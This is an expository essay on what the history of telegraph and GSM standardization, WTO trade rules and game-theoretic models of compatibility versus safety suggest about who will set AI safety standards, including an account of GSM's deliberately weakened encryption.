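# What telecom standardization history suggests about who will set global AI safety standards

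## What standards do, and why compatibility differs from safety

Mobile phones work across borders because governments and companies agreed on common technical rules for radio signals, numbering, handsets and networks. Governments, network operators (the companies that run networks and buy the equipment for them), equipment and chip manufacturers, and patent holders shared this work without a single authority directing it, and their shares changed over time. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are at an earlier stage. As of December 2026, formal standards committees, government institutes and the leading AI companies are all writing rules to limit the harm AI systems can do, and it is not yet clear whose rules developers will follow. The outcome will affect which dangers developers have to test for and who remains exposed to the dangers they don't test for.

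People often compare AI standards with telecom standards because rival states and competing companies reached worldwide agreement in telecom. GSM, the European digital mobile system of the 1990s, spread far beyond Europe. Some of the same organisations now also have a role in AI. The mandate of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has grown to include AI, according to ITU's *Connecting the world and beyond*. But most telecom standards exist so that equipment works together, and a company that ignores them mainly hurts itself. AI safety standards exist to protect people, often people who never bought the product, and a company may benefit from ignoring them. How much of the telecom experience applies to AI safety depends largely on this difference.

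### Standards and the bodies that issue them

A standard is a document that sets out agreed rules or characteristics for common and repeated use. A compatibility standard lets products or networks work together, as a screw thread or a radio protocol does. A safety standard limits the harm a product may do to its users or others.

Definitions differ on who may issue a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) reserve the word for documents that a recognised body has approved by consensus. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) uses this definition rather than a broader one under which rules from any expert body count if they govern practice in fact. On the narrow definition, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models,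 is not a standard, however many developers follow it. The Forum is an industry consortium, meaning a group of companies that writes specifications or guidance under its own rules, whereas a formal standards body issues standards through recognised consensus procedures.

Formal standards bodies differ in who can vote. ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. Fishman (2014), in *Annex to Guidelines on the Establishment of a National Standardization Secretariat*, describes two ways ITU approves its standards, called Recommendations. Governments decide on drafts with policy or regulatory implications. Companies can also comment on other drafts, which become Recommendations if nobody comments within four weeks. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) reports more than 950 members in over 60 countries, but its European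 Standards go through a public enquiry and a weighted national vote, according to its *NSOs Guide*. The rules of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, the two general European standards bodies, also provide for weighted voting.

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the specifications for mobile networks, fits neither category neatly. Under its working procedures (3GPP, 2025), it is a collaboration of seven standards bodies from Japan, China, Europe, the United States, South Korea and India, not a legal entity. Companies and other organisations that belong to one of the seven do the technical work and vote on it. They seek consensus first; if they can't reach it, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. Devopedia lists the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, among 3GPP's "market representation partners", which advise on what the market needs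 but don't vote on the specifications. An individual operator can still vote as a member of one of the seven bodies.

| Body | Members | Who decides | What it issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states; over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations | Governments on texts with policy or regulatory implications; companies also take part on the rest | Recommendations |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | One vote per country | International standards and technical reports |
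| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies in Europe | National members, with weighted votes | European Standards |
| ETSI | Over 950 organisations in more than 60 countries | Weighted national vote on European Standards | European Standards and other telecom documents |
| 3GPP | Seven standards bodies, with their members taking part individually | Individual members, by consensus or 71% of votes cast | Specifications, which the seven bodies convert into standards |
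| GSMA | Mobile operators and related companies | Its members, under its own rules | Industry requirements and guidance |

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

None of these documents has legal force when it is published. The World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, defines a "standard" as a document with which compliance is voluntary and calls one that companies must obey a "technical regulation". A standard gains force when someone with power over a company attaches consequences to whether the company complies.

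The party that requires compliance with a standard is often a customer. Büthe (2010), in *Standards for Global Markets*, notes that large consumers, including government agencies, may demand compliance as a condition of placing an order. Telecom operators were customers of this kind for the manufacturers. Governments are fairly free to set such conditions when they buy for themselves, because their purchasing specifications are covered by a separate WTO agreement on procurement, not the one on product rules. For AI, Roberts and Ziosi expect private purchasing to exert less pressure. In some industries a few dominant firms can demand certificates from all their suppliers, but the buyers of general-purpose AI are scattered across every sector, and few have that much bargaining power.

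Legislators can also write a law in general terms and point to a standard for the details. The European Union does this with harmonised standards. A product that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. CEN and CENELEC are writing these standards for the EU's AI Act. A company can prove compliance another way, but it then has to make the case itself, so most will prefer to follow the standard.

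Certification can work even where no law requires it. A company undergoes conformity assessment (testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a standard) and shares the result with customers, insurers or investors. The certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and Roberts and Ziosi doubt that formal bodies can produce detailed methods for testing the newest AI models in time.

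Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. It may depart from the standard if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective such as safety or national security. Under Article 2.5, a safety regulation that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this presumption.

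A dispute about tinned fish shows how much force this can have. A binding European Communities regulation stopped Peruvian exporters from selling the species *Sardinops sagax* as "sardines", although the Codex Alimentarius, an international collection of voluntary food standards, allowed the name. Peru complained in 2001. According to the US Trade Representative's case summary, *Trade Description of Sardines*, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in September 2002 that the Europeans had not used the Codex standard as a basis for their regulation and had breached Article 2.4. Peru and the European Communities reported a settlement in July 2003.

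Two details of the ruling bear on AI. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the judges held that a standard from a recognised body counts even if its members did not adopt it by consensus. They also required Peru to prove that the Codex standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve the European aims, which it did for fish labels. A country challenging another's strict AI law would have to prove that a milder international standard protected safety equally well, and that would be much harder while experts disagree about how to measure the risks. The treaty also covers products but not services, so countries could dispute whether it applies to an AI model that customers reach only through the internet. And it counts a body as international only if the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can join. The WTO formally recognises ISO, IEC and ITU,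 but a club of a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, does not qualify.

### Four kinds of problem

Whether a standard needs any of this outside force depends on the problem it addresses. The political scientists Abbott and Snidal (2000) drew two distinctions in *International "Standards" and International Governance*. The first separates coordination problems, in which each party gains by doing what the others do, from Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each party gains by leaving the burden to the others. The second separates the effects of products and technologies from the effects of public policy. Together they give four cases, which Roberts and Ziosi use to sort AI standards. In the table, an externality is an effect on someone other than the party that causes it.

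| Problem | In telecom | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological interconnectivity: products must work together | Radio interfaces, signalling, telephone numbers | Moving models and data between systems; little demand so far |
| Transactional interconnectivity: organisations need common terms for their dealings | Roaming agreements between operators | Licences that set terms for sharing open models and datasets |
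| Physical externalities: one party's conduct harms another | Radio interference | Unsafe or unfair behaviour by AI systems |
| Policy externalities: one country's law affects firms elsewhere | Differing national rules for approving equipment | The reach of EU rules to developers abroad |

Telecom standards mainly address interconnectivity, while AI standards mainly address externalities. Roberts and Ziosi attribute the difference to how rarely one company's model has to work with another's outside open-source projects. That may change as AI agents from different companies begin to interact. But a shared protocol for their messages would not make the agents safe, just as a common dialling code does not prevent telephone fraud.

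### A game of compatibility

A small game shows why compatibility standards hold once parties have agreed on them. Two regions must each choose a mobile system, A or B. Region 1's manufacturers already make A and Region 2's make B. Each cell below lists Region 1's payoff first and Region 2's second.

| | Region 2 chooses A | Region 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Region 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
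| **Region 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose both regions have settled on A. Region 2 would have preferred B, but switching alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0, so it stays. For the same reason, Region 1 stays if both have settled on B. Each agreement is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party gains by switching alone, and neither agreement needs an inspector to maintain it.

Reaching agreement is harder. If the regions choose separately, the game has one further equilibrium, in which both choose at random: Region 1 picks A with probability 3/5 and Region 2 picks A with probability 2/5. They then match with probability (3/5 × 2/5) + (2/5 × 3/5) = 12/25, or 48%, for an expected payoff of 1.2 each. Either region would do better by agreeing to the other's preferred standard, which would give it 2. Both therefore gain from meeting to agree on a standard, but each is tempted to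 hold out for the one it prefers.

The same structure appears among companies. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) splits the payoffs into a shared gain from compatibility, here 2, and a private bonus for the side whose design wins, here 1. The bonus may come from equipment already in place, a head start in building products, or patents on the chosen design. When the bonus is small, almost any procedure for choosing a standard works. As it grows, companies fight for their own designs in the market or in a standards committee, and sometimes neither design wins. For example, the rival cellular technologies CDMA and TDMA each ended up with a significant share of the world market.

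*Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner 1991) is about who gets the 3 and who gets the 2. Both agreements in the game lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. A better-designed institution can help the parties avoid (0, 0), but good design doesn't favor (3, 2) over (2, 3). Krasner argued that conflicts in international communications had mostly been about which agreement to choose, and that the relative power of states decided them. In the game, power could mean a home market large enough for Region 1 to build A first and wait, which makes A Region 2's best reply.

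Krasner still saw a use for institutions, since all parties would have been worse off without them. He found little conflict over telecommunications before the 1980s, when states mainly wanted to avoid outcomes that were bad for everyone. Conflict grew once new technologies changed who held power and what they wanted. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from above), he found no common rules. States disagreed on basic principles, and power was very unequal, so the stronger states did as they pleased. If the same pattern holds for AI, repeating telecom's success will depend on a rough balance of power as well as a common need.

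When parties do agree on a standard, the agreement tends to last without enforcement. ITU's Recommendation E.164 defines the structure of international telephone numbers. Compliance is voluntary, but networks apply it widely and the world's public telephone systems rely on it to interoperate, according to CADE's *ITU updates global telephone numbering standard to reflect evolving services*. An operator that invented its own format would cut its customers off from other operators' customers.

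### A game of safety

In the AI example, two developers can each test a new model thoroughly before release, or skip the tests and save time and money. The first number is again the payoff to the party on the left.

| | Developer 2 tests | Developer 2 skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer 1 skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Developer 2 tests, Developer 1 gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. If Developer 2 skips, Developer 1 gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better by one point in either case, so it is a dominant strategy. The same holds for Developer 2, so both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. An agreement to test would not hold by itself, because each developer gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

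A penalty for skipping tests changes this. If a developer that skips loses an amount *f*, skipping yields 4 − *f* against a rival that tests and 2 − *f* against a rival that skips, while testing still yields 3 and 1. Testing is better in both cases when *f* is greater than 1. The penalty could be a fine, a lost government contract, the refusal of a certificate that customers care about, or a court judgment after an accident. Developers respond to the penalty they expect, so the chance of detection matters as much as severity. If inspectors catch one skipped test in four, the loss on being caught has to exceed 4.

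Publishing a standard doesn't change the payoffs in the table, but it defines what counts as testing, which gives a regulator or a large customer something definite to enforce. Enforcement matters because, as Roberts and Ziosi observe, companies need little encouragement to adopt interconnectivity standards, while standards against physical externalities usually need regulatory, reputational or commercial pressure. The experts they interviewed reported low adoption of international AI standards, as the game would lead us to expect.

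The game understates the prospects for cooperation because developers meet repeatedly. Each could test for as long as the other does, and stop for good once the other skips. Testing every round then yields 3 each time, while skipping yields 4 once and 2 in every later round. If a payoff in the next round is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, steady testing is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/2. Two patient developers could therefore maintain a safety standard without any government, but only if each could see whether the other had tested. A company that expected to win the whole market with its next model would also have little reason to be patient.

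In another respect, the game is too optimistic. It assumes that developers are better off when both test, perhaps because an accident at one would damage the reputation of both. But some harms fall almost entirely on other people. If testing for such a harm lowers each developer's payoff by 1 and benefits neither, both prefer that nobody tests, and they have no reason to write a strict standard together. A consortium of developers is likely to cover risks to its members more readily than risks its members only impose on others.

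Once a compatibility standard is agreed, companies can be expected to follow it largely without enforcement, but safety standards are likely to need enforcement. If that is right, telecom companies will have needed little supervision to follow the specifications that connected their networks, and will have been slower to protect users or bystanders where no government or large buyer insisted. In AI, influence over safety standards is then likely to go less to whoever drafts the best text than to whoever can make skipping the tests unprofitable.

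## From the telegraph to GSM, 1865 to 1992

For most of the history of telecommunications, the organisations that agreed on standards also ran the networks that used them, so enforcement was seldom a problem. Most of these organisations belonged to governments. This arrangement was starting to end by 1987, when Europe chose its digital mobile system, GSM, which was one of the last large standards produced this way.

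### Why governments set the first standards

In the early years of the telegraph, messages stopped at national borders, where staff had to translate them into the next country's transmission code before sending them on, according to UN Today's *From the telegraph to digital*. Neighbouring governments made regional agreements to simplify this, and in 1865 representatives of 20 states met in Paris to negotiate a shared agreement. They signed the first International Telegraph Convention on 17 May, after two and a half months of talks. It provided for standard equipment, uniform operating instructions and common rules for tariffs and accounts, according to ITU.

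The convention also created the International Telegraph Union, which later took on telephony and radio and became today's ITU. Each member country has one vote, whatever its population or the size of its network.

ITU's recommendations were voluntary, but this mattered little while the organisations voting on them also ran the networks. As late as 1990, most countries set their standards through the government bodies that provided telephone service, and coordinated them in two ITU committees, as a former ITU official recalls in CircleID's *Global Standards Collaboration* (2023). Dupuis (2007), who headed the French delegation in the GSM work, describes the typical European operator of 1982 in *Operators’ cooperation in early GSM standardisation* as a government-owned monopoly that regulated itself and protected its national equipment makers. A meeting of such bodies brought together nearly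 everyone whose consent was needed. A delegate who accepted a standard worked for the organisation that would buy the equipment and could keep other equipment off the network.

### Incompatible mobile phones

These habits of cooperation did not carry over to the first mobile networks. Bell Laboratories in the United States had developed the cellular system, which divides a territory into small areas, each with its own antenna, so the same frequencies can serve many callers. The American version, AMPS, spread across North America. Britain, Italy and Austria used an adaptation of AMPS, the Nordic countries built a system called NMT, and France, Germany and Italy developed national designs, according to *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013), a history by three participants in the standards work.

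Governments had less reason to agree on a standard for car phones than for telephone lines, because a car phone could be useful without ever leaving the country, while a telephone line has to connect with the neighbouring country's line to carry a call abroad. *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2001) explains that most governments treated mobile telephony as a sideline of the state monopoly and a way to build up the skills of national suppliers, which gave them a reason not to agree. This kept markets small and phones expensive. At the end of 1993, Western Europe had 7.4 million users of analogue mobile systems, fewer than one inhabitant in 40.

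### An empty band and a working group

ITU contributed to GSM mainly by making radio frequencies available. In 1979 its radio conference agreed in principle to open frequencies around 900 MHz to land mobile services. In June 1982 the Netherlands warned CEPT, the association of Western European postal and telephone administrations, that its members would soon fill this band with incompatible systems. The Dutch said Europe would then lose its last chance of a common system in the twentieth century.

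The Nordic administrations supported the Dutch. CEPT set aside two blocks of 25 MHz, one for each direction of a call, and created a working group called Groupe Spécial Mobile, the original meaning of GSM. The group aimed for a new system by the early 1990s, though some delegates wanted only to harmonise the existing ones. Phones on the new system were to work in every CEPT country, and some were to be small enough to carry by hand. At this stage the group's members were almost all network operators, and manufacturers had no seats.

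The plan could still have failed in its two largest markets. In 1983 French and German manufacturers proposed a joint analogue system, which would have kept out the British and Nordic designs. France and Germany dropped it in autumn 1984 and committed to GSM. Dupuis points out that the manufacturers' resistance to foreign systems inadvertently helped GSM. Neither country had adopted NMT or the British system as a stopgap, so both reached the end of the decade with many potential customers and a largely unused 900 MHz band.

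### The contest between radio designs

The group's hardest decision was how phones should share the airwaves. In time division multiple access (TDMA), several phones use the same frequency by taking turns in short time slots. A narrowband design divides the spectrum into many channels with a few phones on each, while a wideband design uses fewer, broader channels with more phones on each. GSM eventually used 200 kHz channels, each carrying eight calls. A 25 MHz block holds 125 such channels, enough for 1,000 calls at once before operators divide the channels among neighbouring cells.

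In December 1986 and January 1987, the French telephone administration's research laboratory in Paris field-tested several prototypes, four of them commissioned by France and Germany. The two remaining candidates were a narrowband system, to which most participants had contributed, and a wideband radio developed in Germany and promoted by Alcatel, the French manufacturer. Dupuis says the wideband radio gave good results but was to a significant extent proprietary.

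When the group met in Madeira in February 1987, all the delegations agreed that the system should be digital, and all except the French and German ones preferred narrowband. As in the compatibility game described earlier, everyone wanted a single radio design, but the company with a head start wanted its own to be chosen. The majority could have outvoted France and Germany, but a European standard that neither country used would have been worth much less. The group therefore continued its technical work while the French and German administrations spent the spring in talks with each other and with Alcatel.

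The four largest Western European countries, France, Germany, Italy and Britain, settled the matter in Bonn on 19 May 1987 by signing a declaration that supported the GSM specification and called for an agreement among operators (Science Museum's *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*). Dupuis calls it a "peace treaty". The declaration confirmed narrowband TDMA. Britain obtained the call for an operators' agreement, and France obtained a commitment to slow frequency hopping, in which a phone and its base station keep changing frequency together during a call so that poor reception on one frequency spoils only part of the conversation. Dupuis, who had himself worked for the adoption of frequency hopping, believes that GSM would soon have lost to a rival technology without it.

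The field tests had narrowed the technical choice, but unanimity required a bargain among governments. These governments still controlled the operators, so they could commit the largest markets to one standard.

### The law on frequencies

The next step was to reserve radio spectrum for GSM. On 25 June 1987 the European Community's governments adopted *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1987), which required member states to set aside part of the 900 MHz band for a pan-European digital service by 1 January 1991. The exclusive part was 9 MHz in each direction, or 45 GSM channels. Governments also had to prepare plans to release the full 25 MHz as demand grew, and according to the directive's preamble, the service could have the whole band to itself within ten years.

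The directive called for a digital service that followed "a common specification" in each member state and was open to users from the others. It did not name GSM, but only GSM was on course to meet that description, and a competing digital system could not have used the reserved frequencies. The European Union opened the band to other systems in 2009.

Participants disagree about how much credit the European Commission deserves. Dupuis writes that it "did not help much", because its experts doubted that the group would reach a consensus or that a digital system was feasible. GSMA's *Our history* credits the Commission with the proposal to reserve the band. Both accounts can be right, since the Commission could secure the frequencies without contributing much to the design.

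### The operators promise to buy

GSM had frequencies and a design, but manufacturers would hesitate to develop chips and base stations without orders, and operators would hesitate to plan networks without equipment. Stephen Temple, a British official, proposed that the operators make a joint commitment. Fifteen operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987, according to GSMA's *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007).

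The signatories promised to use the common standard in their next networks and to open those networks in 1991. According to *All agreed*, a company history from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, the common standard created a market for which manufacturers could plan their investments, and the date gave the project momentum. The memorandum also covered timetables for buying equipment, numbering plans, and the principles by which operators would set tariffs and settle accounts with one another.

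The operators then turned the standard into purchasing documents. During 1988 they sought bids on a shared set of specifications about 3,000 pages long, and in the autumn they signed ten contracts. Hillebrand and colleagues call this the point of no return. Manufacturers' engineers had joined the technical work by then, but only as members of the operators' delegations. The operators had settled the main features before manufacturers could take part independently.

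That changed in 1989, when CEPT handed the work to ETSI, founded the year before. Manufacturers could now take part as members, and ETSI also inherited an unsettled argument over patents. The larger membership brought more engineers to a huge drafting task. In January 1990 the committee froze the first phase of the standard, after which it would correct errors but add no features. It had left much out to meet the launch date. The first phase, about 5,000 pages, covered telephone calls, international roaming, encryption and a few extras such as call forwarding, but the committee postponed text messages. The operators' group also organised the purchase of a common simulator, which several operators could use to test new phones against the standard.

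### Launch and spread

Most networks missed the promised date of 1 July 1991. Only two operators were ready that day, according to Ericsson's *Run-up to the GSM premiere*. Radiolinja in Finland began commercial service in January 1992, and 13 networks in seven areas were on air by the end of that year, according to Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones*.

GSM then grew rapidly, passing one million subscribers in 1993 and ten million in 1995, according to Ericsson's *The first million GSM subscribers*. By the end of 1993, 70 operators from 48 countries had signed the memorandum. Telstra of Australia gave the first sign that GSM would spread beyond Europe. China adopted it as a national standard in 1994, and American operators later used a version at 1900 MHz. By 2007, GSMA counted more than 2.5 billion users of GSM and its successors in 218 countries and territories. Its spread surprised even members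 of the original working group, according to Ericsson's *GSM changes everything*.

Funk and Methe (2001) argue in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms in the creation and diffusion of global standards* that when a large country or region commits to one standard, forecasts of its number of users jump at once. Operators elsewhere can then expect cheap phones and a wide choice of suppliers, so they choose the same system. In a later chapter, *Market and Committee Mechanisms in Setting Global Standards*, Funk (2002) concludes that national and regional committees selected the standards and economies of scale made some of them global.

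On this account, GSM became a world standard without a global vote, and countries outside Europe accepted a design they had not helped choose. Changing the design afterwards was awkward. When Chinese operators needed a larger address space for their networks, ETSI's rules let them join its work only as observers and, later, as associate members.

### The American alternative

The United States took nearly the opposite course. Its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had approved a single analogue standard in the early 1980s, when Europe had several, but it let operators choose the standard for the new digital frequencies. Europe and the United States also differed in other ways that affected how quickly people bought phones.

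| | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue systems | Several, mostly incompatible | One, AMPS |
| Digital systems | GSM | Four: CDMA, TDMA, GSM and iDEN |
| New frequencies for digital service | Reserved by law in 1987, for use by 1991 | Allocated in 1994; first main auction ended in March 1995 |
| Who paid for a call to a mobile phone | The caller | The person receiving it |

Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, question whether the lack of a common American standard did much harm. Compatibility in their sense means that the same phone works on different networks. Interconnection means that customers of one network can call customers of another, which Americans could do even though their networks used different radio systems. Customers therefore lost little as long as each network covered the country, and by 2003 CDMA, TDMA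 and GSM all had nearly nationwide coverage. The compatibility game described earlier gave both sides a payoff of zero if they chose different systems. That was too low for American mobile telephony, because phones on different systems could still call each other and the losses came only from smaller production runs and poorer roaming.

Statistical studies generally find that a single standard sped up the spread of mobile phones, but the evidence is much stronger for analogue systems than for digital ones. Gruber and Verboven compared 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. In their more detailed estimates, competing analogue systems slowed growth by about 6–7% a year. The estimated effect of competing digital systems was also negative, but only eight countries had more than one digital system, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

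Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, used a smaller group of industrialised countries and data up to 2000. Countries with one digital standard launched service earlier, and their customers adopted it faster. The effect on adoption appeared only when the model accounted for prices and adoption affecting each other and for earlier launches in countries with promising markets. A simpler model showed no clear effect. Nokia, which profited from GSM, helped to fund the research.

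The same study found that a single standard was associated with higher call prices. Where operators used different radio systems, customers had to buy a new phone to switch, so they were less likely to leave. These operators therefore had more reason to cut prices early to win customers they could expect to keep. Koski and Kretschmer could not say whether faster adoption was worth the higher prices. They also found slower adoption in the three countries where people paid to receive calls, the United States, Canada and Mexico, which makes it harder to blame slow American growth on the choice of standards.

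**Innovation.** The best argument for the American approach is CDMA, in which many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once and the receiver tells them apart by their codes. CDMA could usually fit more calls than GSM into the same amount of spectrum. Europe's single standard excluded it, but American operators adopted it, and Europe later built its own third-generation system, WCDMA, on a variant of the technique.

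*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) offers a theory of why this might happen. In its model, two firms can spend on research to improve their technology. If they already share a standard, an improvement by either firm benefits both, so each is tempted to let the other pay. Suppose a firm is worth 10 with the old technology and 20 when both firms share the improved one. If their standards are separate and only one firm succeeds, they then negotiate a common standard that leaves the leader worth 22 and the laggard worth 18. Suppose also that the rival has a 50% chance of success and that profits arrive without delay.

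Under a common standard, a firm's own success adds 10 if the rival fails and nothing if the rival succeeds, an average of 5. With separate standards, it adds 12 if the rival fails (22 instead of 10) and 2 if the rival succeeds (20 instead of 18), an average of 7. Firms therefore have more reason to do research before they agree on a standard. The model shows that delaying a standard can be beneficial, but not whether it was in mobile telephony. The Europeans also did some research before agreeing on a design, since the Paris field tests compared rival prototypes.

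The later record is also mixed. In January 2003, CDMA2000, the American successor to CDMA, had nearly 32 million subscribers, while WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's choice might prove very costly. Yet the industry united behind the fourth-generation standard, LTE, which grew out of GSM and WCDMA. Pelkmans (2001), in *The GSM standard*, attributes GSM's success in Europe to careful coordination among public and private bodies at several levels, and contrasts this with the uncooperative American process. Gandal and colleagues left open which approach had served customers better, and the studies of adoption and prices do not settle the question.

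### Was early agreement decisive?

Incompatible telegraph practices were already common by 1865, which is why messages had to stop at borders. This weakens the case for haste on AI in *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the 1865 convention succeeded because states agreed before incompatible telegraph systems had become entrenched. GSM also followed a generation of incompatible analogue networks. Europe got a second chance because digital technology required new equipment anyway and much of the new band was still free.

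Spectrum policy explains a good part of Europe's lead over the United States. GSM had a million users before the FCC began its main auctions of digital frequencies in December 1994. If the United States had chosen GSM in 1987, its operators would still have had to wait for those frequencies. The amount of spectrum also matters. *Endogenous Sunk Costs in Mobile Telecommunications* (Gruber 2002) shows that more spectrum leaves room for more operators. Gruber and Verboven found that competition between operators sped up adoption, with an effect two and a half to five times as large for digital service as for analogue. Some of the growth credited to GSM probably came from licensing a second or third operator, which a country could do with any standard.

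Market size is a less independent explanation, because in Europe it depended on countries agreeing on a common standard. AMPS spread abroad from one large home market, but no European country had a market that size, so Europeans had to combine theirs. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, argues that GSM gave European manufacturers a market large enough for economies of scale, which helped them become world leaders. Without a common standard, those manufacturers would have kept serving small national markets, even with plenty of spectrum.

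Early agreement did not guarantee success in Europe's next attempt. European governments and companies again settled on one system early, this time WCDMA, and the European Union required operators to offer third-generation service by the end of 2002. No operator in its member countries met that deadline with WCDMA, according to Gandal and colleagues. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) recounts that Europe and Japan had hoped for a single design on one worldwide band, but the plan failed. WCDMA was essentially incompatible with operators' existing GSM networks, and its equipment took longer to develop than most people had expected.

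Early agreement seems to have been necessary for GSM's success in Europe, but it worked because governments controlled a radio band that every operator needed and because the operators had promised to buy GSM equipment. The GSM case supports early AI standards only where they have similar backing.

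## Which risks mobile standards covered and which they left out

The operators who designed GSM also decided which dangers it would guard against. They focused on fraud, which cost them money, and on eavesdropping over the radio link, which worried their customers. Governments limited how strong the encryption could be, and later had wiretapping functions written into the specifications. A scientific commission outside the standards bodies set the health limits for radio waves. Nobody set out to address how phones would affect people's habits.

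### What GSM protected

GSM's designers aimed to make a mobile call as secure as one on the fixed telephone network, as Brookson explained in *GSM Security* (1994). Brookson worked for British Telecommunications and was security rapporteur for the operators that had signed the GSM memorandum. Their analysis identified the radio link as the weakest point, because outsiders could easily intercept it. Operators wanted to be sure of billing the right person, and customers wanted some privacy. The designers also wanted to stop operators from compromising one another's security, whether by accident or under competitive pressure. The security measures had to be cheap and could not noticeably delay a call.

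Each customer's SIM card holds a secret key, and the customer's operator keeps a copy. When the phone connects, the network sends it a random number. The card combines this number with the key and returns the result, which the network compares with the correct answer. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next random number will be different. The phone and the network also derive a temporary key, which encrypts the call over the radio link. When a customer travels abroad, the home operator sends the foreign network a supply of random numbers with their correct answers and temporary keys. The foreign network can then check the phone without receiving the secret key.

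The network verified the phone, but the phone did not verify the network, so equipment posing as a base station could deceive it. *Security in 3GPP Mobile Networks* lists this weakness among the documented faults of second-generation systems. The one-way check suited the operators, since an impostor phone could run up unpaid bills, while an impostor base station mainly harmed the customer. It also followed from the modest goal of matching the fixed network, where callers could not verify the network either.

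### Pressure for weaker ciphers

Longer keys make encryption stronger, because each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper would have to try. In *Sources: We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's*, an article for the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, Færaas (2014) reported the recollections of four men who helped create GSM's encryption. They said that political bargaining had made the cipher, A5/1, weaker than the technology allowed.

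Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor recalled that the first proposal for GSM encryption was a 128-bit key, which engineers expected to stay secure for 15 years. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* quotes him as saying that the British wanted 48 bits. The West Germans objected because they feared spying from East Germany. The delegates settled on a 64-bit key with the last ten bits set to zero, so only 54 bits were secret. An eavesdropper had 64 times as many keys to try as under the British proposal, but only about a thousandth as many as with a true 64-bit key.

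The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014) reports that Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate had told him the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. Another participant, Michel Mouly, said countries outside Western Europe had also been involved but did not name them. Both men were recalling events from some 25 years earlier, and Haug's account is second-hand. A shorter key also made commercial sense, because export controls would have kept phones with 128-bit encryption out of communist Eastern Europe. But those controls were government policy too, so on either explanation governments kept the encryption weaker than engineers had proposed.

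The same controls led to a second, weaker cipher, A5/2. Barkan, Biham and Keller recount that governments restricted the export of A5/1, and as GSM spread beyond Europe, its sponsors needed a cipher they could ship anywhere. Under the operators' rules, operators in CEPT member countries could use A5/1, and those elsewhere were to use A5/2. A network could also run with no encryption.

A5/2 gave very little protection. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, Wagner (2003) put its strength at roughly that of DES, an older American cipher, with a 17-bit key. A computer can try all 131,072 such keys almost instantly. Countries that had taken no part in designing GSM therefore received its weakest encryption. Europeans were also partly exposed to A5/2, because Brookson planned for all future phones to support both ciphers and unencrypted calls so that manufacturers could sell the same phones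 everywhere.

### The weakness in GEA-1

GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s, needed its own cipher. ETSI's security experts designed one, GEA-1, in 1998. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. The requirements specified a 64-bit key, but also that the cipher should be "generally exportable" under the restrictions then in force. ETSI's evaluators concluded that GEA-1 met European export rules and adequately protected against eavesdropping.

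Outsiders could not easily check this, because ETSI did not publish the design. More than 20 years later, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, analysed a copy from an anonymous source. GEA-1 uses the key to set the starting positions of three registers, small memory units that together generate the encrypting sequence. Two of these registers together should have had close to 2⁶⁴ possible starting positions, but the design allowed only 2⁴⁰, about 17 million times fewer, which limited the cipher's effective strength to 40 bits.

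To test whether GEA-1's weakness could be accidental, the researchers generated a million random variants of the design. None lost nearly as much strength. They also pointed to a 1998 French decree that let people use and import a cipher without authorisation if trying every key took no more than 2⁴⁰ attempts. They inferred that the designers had deliberately weakened GEA-1 to satisfy export rules. Knight reports in *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design* that ETSI then admitted this.

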